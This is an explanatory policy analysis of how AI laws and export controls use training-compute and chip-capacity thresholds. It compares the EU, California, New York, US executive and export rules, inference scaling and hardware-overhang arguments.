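A drop in training compute like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 can change a developer's legal duties only if the law measures training compute. The main AI safety laws in force in December 2026, those of the European Union and California, apply once training a single model takes more than a set number of FLOP. California's law also takes a developer's revenue into account, as New York's will from January 2027. The rules that count chips are mostly American export controls.

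### The European Union's presumption

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a training-compute threshold for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. If training a model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

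This is only a presumption, so a provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of users.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, which was released a few days after the duties began.

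The threshold was chosen in 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so by April 2026. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models it estimated were above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 it could not rule out.

A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's draft had proposed an even lower one (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

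### What counts towards the total

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers calculating training compute should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters. If a developer starts from an existing model or merges several, the compute used to train those models counts too.

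The compute used to generate synthetic data counts as training compute unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes compute for data the developer later discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

The compute used to generate training data can add a lot to the total. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a second model of the same size on the best tenth of them. Generating all the tokens takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold, while training on the best tenth takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

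Providers can leave out much of the other work that goes into developing a model:

- evaluations and safety tests
- exploratory research, and synthetic data experiments that fail
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a "parent" model that the developer uses to teach a smaller one

The Commission excludes exploratory research from the total because it improves the model only through what the researchers learn. The total is therefore close to the compute used for a final training run and for generating its data. It can be far below a company's R&D compute, most of which goes to work other than final runs.

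If GPT-4.5 generated private training data for GPT-5, the EU would require OpenAI to count the compute used to generate the data towards GPT-5's total, but not the compute used to train GPT-4.5, because the EU excludes parent models.

The Commission's annex on training compute does not mention failed training runs. If a run crashes and the developer resumes it from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy should count, because it contributed to the finished model. A run that the developer abandons altogether is more like exploratory research, since the developer keeps only what it learned. This is the most natural reading of the general rule, but the Commission could read it differently.

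A company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. CADE adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission's AI Office will base its enforcement on them.

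### Where chip numbers enter a training threshold

Providers may calculate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware. The Commission's formula for the hardware method is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is each chip's peak FLOP/s, and U is average utilization. This is the accounting identity for a fleet, applied to a single model. It needs no term for uninstalled chips or chips doing other work, because N includes only the chips that worked on this model.

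One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours of chip time on H100s. That is N × L, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and assumes 50% utilization:

C = 1.33 × 10^9 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission gives the model's training compute as 6.5 × 10^23, which is well above the 10^23 line for general-purpose models. The model would have needed about 15 times as much compute to reach 10^25.

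In the example, the developer reported only the total chip-hours, not how many chips it used. That is enough for the calculation, because a thousand chips running for a hundred hours do the same work as a hundred chips running for a thousand. On the Commission's assumptions, it takes about 5.6 million H100-hours to reach the EU threshold:

| H100s in the training run | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
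| 1,000 | 234 days |
| 10,000 | 23 days |
| 100,000 | just over 2 days |

More chips let a developer reach the threshold sooner, but they don't raise a model's total training compute unless the developer also does more training. Buying 100,000 H100s and leaving them unused adds nothing to that total.

Operations count equally at any precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic does not change the total for a given model, although the chips could finish in about half the time.

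The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data or failed runs, so what counts toward the total is less clear than under the Commission's guidelines.

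A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations, so its duties can begin before it reaches that total. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

SB 53 combines this training threshold with a revenue threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally.

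New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which passed them early in 2026. The amended law uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also requires large developers to submit information about themselves to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

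The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a spending test instead of a revenue test. It applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A 10^26 FLOP run on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, so at those prices almost any company that crossed the training threshold would also have met the spending test.

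Under a revenue test, a start-up with no sales could spend a billion dollars on training and still not count as a large developer. Even a company with huge revenue and hundreds of thousands of chips has no duties under either state law unless it trains a frontier model.

### Bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were in Congress, and none had become law. Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

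- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The duties that Transformer describes all concern models, their release and what they can do, and none depends on how many chips a company holds. The limit on capability growth is the least like a compute threshold, because a model can improve without more training compute, as GPT-5 probably did.

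### The order that counted both

The United States once had a reporting rule with triggers for both training and hardware. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, a company had to report to the government if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. It also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second for AI training, if the cluster's machines were in one data centre and connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

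Under the cluster trigger, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and computing power, even if the cluster was idle.

The order set its cluster trigger at 10^20 operations per second but did not specify a precision. The trigger equals about 101,000 H100s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, or about half as many at 8 bits. A cluster of 101,000 H100s training in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization would reach the order's model trigger in 29 days.

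### Export controls

American export controls avoid most of this ambiguity by measuring chips in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100's TPP is 15,832 at both 8 bits (1,979 × 8) and 16 bits (989.5 × 16).

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have used TPP to cap chip exports by country. Most countries that were neither close allies nor under an American arms embargo would each have had a basic allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. Some companies could have obtained separate authorisation to exceed it. The SIA (2025), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, objected to this "country-by-country quota system" partly because it would apply regardless of how buyers used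 the chips.

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, some buyers in allied countries would have had to certify that they would not pass the chips on, including by renting out access to them. If the chips totaled more than 253 million TPP, the US government would have had to receive the certificate before they were shipped.

The rule also had a training threshold. It would have restricted exports of a model's weights (its parameters) if training took more than 10^26 operations and the developer had not made the weights public. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the government considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

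None of this took effect in practice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced a smaller cap in January 2026. The Bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China, but it agreed to consider them case by case. The revision capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the shipments of that product to American customers. The cap therefore rises with American sales, and it limits how quickly China's chip stock can grow but not how large it can become.

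### Renting chips from abroad

The rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule also added a capacity threshold. Chinese companies could not freely buy the most advanced American chips but could rent them in data centres elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

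"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is only about 760 H100s, or around 300 of Nvidia's newer GB200s. The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones that share work, so an operator may not be able to avoid it by spreading customers across sites.

The rule can also apply after the chips are installed. If a data centre starts renting more than the permitted capacity to Chinese companies, the operator needs a licence even if the original sale did not. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

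The new threshold depends on the capacity customers can use, not on how many operations they actually run. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt, so two data centres with the same number of chips and customers from the same country can have different duties depending on what their chips are used for.

A separate part of the rule has no minimum size. It requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau thinks buyers there are especially likely to divert them. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

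These capacity thresholds are very different in size. The last column below assumes that all the chips train one model in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization:

| Capacity threshold | H100s | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, one cluster | about 101,000 | 29 days |
| Diffusion Rule, basic country cap | about 50,000 | 2 months |
| Diffusion Rule, certificate in advance | about 16,000 | 6 months |
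| Remote access rule | about 760 | over 10 years |

A Chinese customer renting just enough chips to reach the remote access threshold would need more than a year to train a model to the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Bureau says it wants to stop such companies from using the chips to run advanced models as well as to train them.

### China's capacity targets

China's government has set targets for computing capacity. In 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other government bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of computing power by 2025. One EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s. Of the total, 35%, or about 105 EFLOPS, was to be "intelligent" computing, meaning capacity suited to AI.

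If those are 16-bit operations, the AI target equals the capacity of about 106,000 H100s. That target, for all of China, was roughly the capacity at which Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed the same month, would have required a company to report a single American cluster.

A local government could help meet such a target by building a data centre that nobody used. The plan directs officials to monitor how much data-centre space is occupied, and to examine new projects more closely in areas where the rate is below 50%. This is only a partial check, because an occupied rack may still hold idle chips.

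### The rules compared

Stock and flow refer to compute in this table, although the revenue tests also measure a flow, of money.

| Rule | Quantity measured | Stock or flow | Status in December 2026 | Who must report or apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP to train a model | Flow | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | The model's provider |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations to train a model; revenue above $500 million for extra duties | Flow | In force | Frontier developers |
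| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds as California | Flow | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers |
| Executive Order 14110, models | More than 10^26 operations to train a model | Flow | Revoked January 2025 | Developers |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Stock | Revoked January 2025 | Whoever had or acquired the cluster |
| AI Diffusion Rule, country caps | 790 million TPP per country | Stock (limit on additions) | Rescinded, never enforced | Exporters |
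| AI Diffusion Rule, model weights | More than 10^26 operations to train a model | Flow | Rescinded, never enforced | Exporters of the weights |
| US policy on chip sales to China | Shipments relative to American sales | Stock (limit on additions) | Issued January 2026 | Exporters |
| US remote access rule | More than 12 million TPP available to certain foreign customers | Stock | In force since 19 November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data centre operators |
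| China's 2023 action plan | 300 EFLOPS nationally | Stock | Target year has passed | Nobody; it is a planning target |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Mainly models and their capabilities | Neither, in the duties described | Not law | AI developers |

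## Would a divergence break compute thresholds?

A divergence would not break training thresholds. The EU, California and New York count the FLOP that went into one model, so chips that sit idle or do other work don't affect the total. But a divergence could invalidate the assumption that anyone who holds many chips is doing a lot of training. Regulators rely on this assumption when they use a capacity threshold to find developers, and forecasters rely on it when they predict how many models a law will cover.

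### Three ways for training to fall

Suppose a developer has 150,000 H100s in one data centre and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It then buys more chips, but its training compute falls.

If the chips sit idle, the existing model's training total doesn't change, so the developer's duties continue. No new model crosses the threshold, so no new duties begin, which is the right result. The cluster trigger in Executive Order 14110, had it survived, would still have applied to the data centre. That would have been an accurate sign that the developer could start training, but not that it was doing so.

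If the chips move to inference, the training total again stays the same. Serving more customers does not make a model more capable, though spending more compute on each answer can. A capacity threshold would apply even to a data centre that does no training, which is a false positive if the purpose is to detect training. Under the American remote access rule, this result is intended, because the Bureau of Industry and Security also wants to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models on rented chips.

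If the developer trains a smaller but stronger model, thresholds on training compute and on cluster size can both miss it. Suppose the new model takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold covers it but California's does not, although the developer keeps its company-wide duties in California because of its earlier model. About 16,000 H100s could finish this run in 90 days at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. A rival that owned only that many chips would have been far below the cluster trigger, which equalled about 101,000 H100s. Even GPT-4.5 probably used no more than 100,000.

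| Rule or forecast | Idle chips | Chips moved to inference | Smaller run, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Unaffected | Unaffected, but misses gains from using more compute per answer | Misses the model if its total is below the line |
| Capacity threshold used to find who is training | Fires wrongly | Fires wrongly | Misses developers with smaller clusters |
| Capacity threshold used to find who could train or run models | Unaffected | Unaffected | Misses developers with smaller clusters |
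| Forecast of regulated models based on chips | Too high | Too high | Too high, and leaves out strong models below the line |

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined the two kinds of threshold by basing a capacity threshold on a training total. According to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, data centres would have had to check the identity of any customer using compute "sufficient to train a covered model". This would have included customers who used the chips only for inference. A test like this also needs a time limit, because 760 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in ten and a half years.

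### Forecasts that start from chips

The forecast in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) depends on chips. Epoch AI estimates the size of each year's largest training run from what developers will spend on hardware for it, how much computing power that money buys, and how long the run lasts. It then assumes that other models will spread out below the largest one roughly as they have since 2010, and counts how many exceed each threshold.

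The median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030, the median forecast is 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

The weak step is inferring the size of the largest training run from the amount of hardware. If the largest run had grown from Grok 4's level at the 4.6-fold annual rate in Epoch AI's median scenario, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra probably used about a quarter as much, even though the chip supply had kept growing quickly.

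This difference changes who falls under the law. Epoch AI treats a model as close to the frontier if it used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. If the largest run used 3 × 10^27, that cutoff is 3 × 10^26, so every model close to the frontier would be above California's threshold. If the largest run used Astra's estimated total, the cutoff is 7.7 × 10^25, so some of these models would be below the threshold. A larger undisclosed run would narrow the difference, but a forecaster can't assume one happened just because the chips exist.

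Overestimating how many models will exceed a compute threshold could do harm. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that the growing number of models could strain regulators, and an obvious response is to raise the threshold. If fewer models exceed the original threshold than forecast, the higher one exempts developers that regulators had the capacity to oversee.

### Is training compute still a good first filter?

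The harder problem for training thresholds is a model that becomes more capable without more training compute. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer, at the time. Cohere made similar arguments to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

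Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data, better fine-tuning and more compute at inference can all improve a model, and a threshold misses much of the gain. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also objects that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

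The examples are weaker than they look because they compare parameter counts rather than FLOP. A small model trained on much more text can use as much compute as a large one. The examples also compare newer models with older ones, so they show that training methods improved, which defenders of thresholds accept.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, because the two are linked only through a model's prediction error and capabilities, and none of these links is exact. They still prefer it as a first filter because better proxies, such as capability tests, are not available before training begins. If a low-risk model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to evaluate it, but the results can then show that it needs no further safeguards.

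This defence works well for harmless models above the threshold but less well for dangerous ones below it, because nobody evaluates models that fall below the threshold. Hooker's criticism therefore matters most if a model below the threshold can do what regulators fear. Evidence that small models beat older large ones is not enough to show that one can.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argued that the frontier models had always been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 weakened that claim, since it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks and probably took less compute to train. But a first filter only has to put the dangerous models above the threshold, so it can work even if compute doesn't rank models correctly. If GPT-5's pre-training took about as much compute as GPT-4o's, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-5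 was still above the EU's threshold. It would have passed 10^26 FLOP only if its post-training took more compute than its pre-training.

### Experiments and post-training

Experiments can weaken a training threshold, even though they add nothing to a model's total, because researchers use them to find methods that achieve the same performance with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that such progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years. At the high end, that tenfold drop would take about seven months.

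The chip stock affects training thresholds indirectly. A developer that uses new chips for experiments can find better methods, then use them to train stronger models without crossing the threshold. It is unclear how much the extra chips would speed up this research, because researchers also need ideas and time.

Heim and Koessler expected efficiency to improve gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. They also argued that developers cannot easily avoid a threshold, because with any given method, less compute means a weaker model. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* replies that thresholds give developers another reason to look for methods that need less compute. That is true, but they already have a strong financial reason. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs around $140 million, so halving the compute saves about $70 million whether or not a law applies.

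Heim and Koessler's advice about post-training has become outdated faster. In 2024 they recommended counting only pre-training compute, because post-training had never used more than about 14% as much compute as pre-training in the large models that they knew of, and measuring every fine-tuned version would have been a burden. This was reasonable at those levels, although they acknowledged that post-training enhancements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

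Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. If another developer used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for each stage, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. California's rule would cover that model because it counts both stages, while a rule with the same threshold that counted only pre-training would not.

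Better post-training also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's compute figure. In tests on models with known totals, Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For GPT-4.5, the benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the middle estimate from hardware. Only the hardware estimate is above California's threshold. Epoch AI does not use the benchmark method for reasoning models, because their scores also reflect the extra compute they use to answer.

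### More compute per answer

The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much a model can gain from compute at inference. Without searching ahead, it had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search, the same trained network reached 5,185, far above the earlier program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A training compute threshold would treat the two versions as the same model.

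Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that language models could do something similar and that this "threatens to break" the whole approach of training thresholds. Ord's rule of thumb adds the two kinds of compute on a logarithmic scale, where "inference" means the factor by which a developer increases the compute used per task:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten of training compute + 0.7 × powers of ten of inference

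A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, could be given 10,000 times the usual inference compute for each task. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Few people could afford that much inference for every question, but someone who wanted help with one dangerous task could pay for it.

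Ord acknowledged that many techniques for using more inference reach a plateau, beyond which extra compute stops helping. But developers were raising those plateaus quickly, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the argument against published benchmark results. The work came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has a stake in the answer because it has proposed an international agreement based on training thresholds.

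Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens they needed to reach the same score. Models trained with around 10^25 FLOP used about 111,000 tokens over the whole test to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute used about 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the trade-off as about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference for a tenfold reduction in training compute, although these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because each one takes more FLOP in a larger model.

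An exchange rate of 1.4 to 1 is nearly the same as Ord's, since 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43. The two analyses differ on how far the exchange can go. Ord's example needs the rate to hold across a thousandfold difference in training compute, but the GPQA comparison covers only a tenfold one. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period studied and that models with more training compute did better at any number of tokens. If those patterns hold, a model's training compute still limits what it can do with more inference.

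The benefit of extra inference also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute to train as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer service agents. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that training compute matters most for harder and longer tasks, which is reassuring for compute thresholds if the dangerous tasks are also hard and long.

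This evidence is only partly reassuring. Public results are sparse, and most of the tests concern science, mathematics and programming. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a program selects the best. The number of tokens that models can use before their scores level off has also generally risen over time.

The price of inference is falling too. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year, though other methods give estimates from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. At 73-fold, work that costs $10,000 this year would cost about $140 next year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the same point about falling costs in reply to Ord's later work. So high prices protect only briefly against heavy use of inference. However, part of the fall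 comes from newly trained models, which a threshold might cover.

Researchers also disagree about how much recent progress depends on inference. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that models use more compute partly because people give them larger tasks. A model uses more tokens to write a whole program than to write a single function, even if it is no less efficient at the larger task.

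By October 2025 Ord had softened his conclusion. He said inference scaling "complicates" thresholds but did not think governments necessarily had to abandon them, because models with a lot of training compute also benefit from inference and are still likely to be the most capable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) similarly calls training thresholds necessary but not sufficient. It compares the EU's threshold, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

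That is true of what triggers the duties, but less true of the duties themselves. Ord points out that the EU's code of practice requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess a model's risks. The main gap is therefore that nobody has to test a model that falls below the threshold but becomes dangerous with heavy inference.

### Inference that feeds training

Developers can also use inference to improve the next model. They have a model use a lot of compute on hard problems, keep its best answers, and train a new model to produce similar answers with less compute. AlphaGo Zero repeated this cycle more than a thousand times. It is unknown whether language models can improve as much this way, and Ord considered the lack of public success by October 2025 a reason for doubt.

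In this case, a company would use more inference because it was training better models. The EU counts the compute used to generate private training data, so generating this data is less of a loophole than heavy inference after release. Ruiloba Portilla still considers generating this data the greater challenge to thresholds, because falling inference costs make it cheaper to produce. If costs fall because each answer takes fewer FLOP, the same data also adds less to the compute total.

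Ord worried that a developer could improve its models a great deal internally before outsiders knew, because he argued that the EU requires oversight only once a company places a model on the EU market. Ansari cites legal work by Pistillo that found the EU AI Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the Act's duties require when a company runs a model.

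### How quickly could idle chips cross a threshold?

Idle chips still shorten the time to threshold, which is how long a developer's fleet would need to reach a given training total. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second:

| Fleet | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days |
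| 1 million H100e | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 4 million H100e | under 2 hours | about 17.5 hours | just over 7 days |

The last row covers the chips that had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025, assuming installation took one quarter. Nobody could have trained a model on those chips in 17.5 hours.

A lack of power alone would have prevented it. If all of them had been H100s, they would have needed about 5.8 gigawatts, including power for their share of servers and other equipment. Newer GB200s would have needed about 3.3 gigawatts for the same capacity. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the time.

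The chips also belonged to many companies in many places. In a large training run, chips constantly exchange results, so a slow connection between two sites can hold up the whole run. Ord notes that training benefits from having its compute in one data centre, whereas inference can easily be split across several. Even now, Colossus 2, one of the largest sites, has about 1.5 million H100e. The uninstalled chips would also have included designs from different makers, which need different software and run at different speeds.

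Even a single site of that size would probably not reach 40% utilization. At the 11% that press reports gave for xAI's fleet, the same run would take about 64 hours. Adding chips also cannot shorten a run indefinitely, because training steps must happen in sequence. More chips can process more text in each step, but beyond some point the extra text improves the model very little.

If the estimate is right, most of the 4 million H100e were on their way into data centres rather than being held in reserve, and they would have been in use for other work by the time engineers could have linked them.

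However, a developer could train a model above 10^26 FLOP in a month with 100,000 H100e, a fortieth of those 4 million, if they were in one well-connected data centre. Barnett argues that the chips governments fail to track may be enough for a large secret training run, even if they are a small share of the world's stock. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China is 300,000 H100e. These could reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten days, but only if they were in one cluster rather than spread among many small companies, unless methods for training across distant sites improve.

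Barnett also warns that governments might stockpile chips before an international ban on large training runs so they could hide some once it began. Under such a ban, a capacity threshold that applies to idle chips would be working as intended. Waiting for total training compute to rise would leave little time to act, because a hidden cluster of a million H100e would pass 10^26 FLOP in three days.

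Idle chips also matter for running models. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a few GPUs are enough to run it. If each copy needs eight, a cluster of 100,000 could run 12,500 copies as soon as training ended. If heavy inference means each copy needs 100 times as much compute, the same cluster can run only 125.

### Hardware overhang

A ban on large training runs would cause the most dramatic divergence between chip stocks and training compute. If chipmakers kept producing during the ban, developers would be able to train much larger models than they were allowed to. This gap is called a hardware overhang. The fear is that developers would use all the extra capacity as soon as the ban ended, and AI would improve suddenly instead of gradually.

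*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that capabilities could "jump up almost overnight", and that a longer pause would lead to a larger jump. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would make a rapid and discontinuous advance more likely. A sudden jump would give researchers less time to study each new level of capability, and governments less time to respond.

If the chip stock grew 2.5-fold a year during a three-year pause, it would be about 16 times as large by the end. A developer could then run a training job 16 times as large as before, using the same share of the world's chips for the same length of time. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier training since 2020, a 16-fold increase would normally take about 20 months. More chips alone would therefore make up a little over half of the three years of lost growth in training compute.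 Better training methods could add to the jump if research continued during the pause.

The size of the jump therefore depends on whether chip production would keep growing. *Against argument from overhang risk*, written in 2023 and published in 2024, argues that it would not, because with large runs banned, AI companies would buy fewer chips, chipmakers would invest less in new designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. If the chip stock grew by only 10% a year, it would be a third larger after three years.

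Readers of the post replied that people would still want to run existing models. That reply is stronger now than in 2023. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, and customers were short of chips throughout 2026. Developers could also still do smaller training runs under a cap on the largest ones. Demand for AI chips would probably fall, but much less than if they were used mainly for training.

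One reader went further and calculated that a training run after a three-year pause could be 32,000 times as large in effect. The calculation assumed that a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing power after three years, that methods would improve equally fast, and that spending would be much higher. A dollar would buy only 3.3 times as much computing power after three years if chips improved at Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year per dollar.

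Evidence from other technologies mostly counts against overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds no good example of an outside event stopping a technology's progress while its main input kept improving, followed by a rapid catch-up.

The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not resume significantly until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it did not quite return to its old trend and soon stalled again.

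Jet engines kept improving because almost all of their buyers wanted them for something other than breaking land speed records. AI chips are now partly in the same position because so many of them run finished models. This makes the land speed record, the only near-example the search found, more relevant to AI than it was when the search was published in 2023. But one case from a sport that few people spent money on is weak evidence either way.

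AI Impacts also doubts that a ban would end all at once. Governments often extend temporary restrictions or replace them with permanent ones. In 1974, for instance, the US National Academy of Sciences stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. If a cap on training rose in stages, developers could use the accumulated chips only gradually.

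Developers might also struggle to use them all at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a developer would do better on a 10^28 FLOP training run if it had done a 10^27 FLOP run the year before. A company that had skipped the intermediate runs would discover its mistakes during the full-scale run. How much this would slow it down is one of the main uncertainties.

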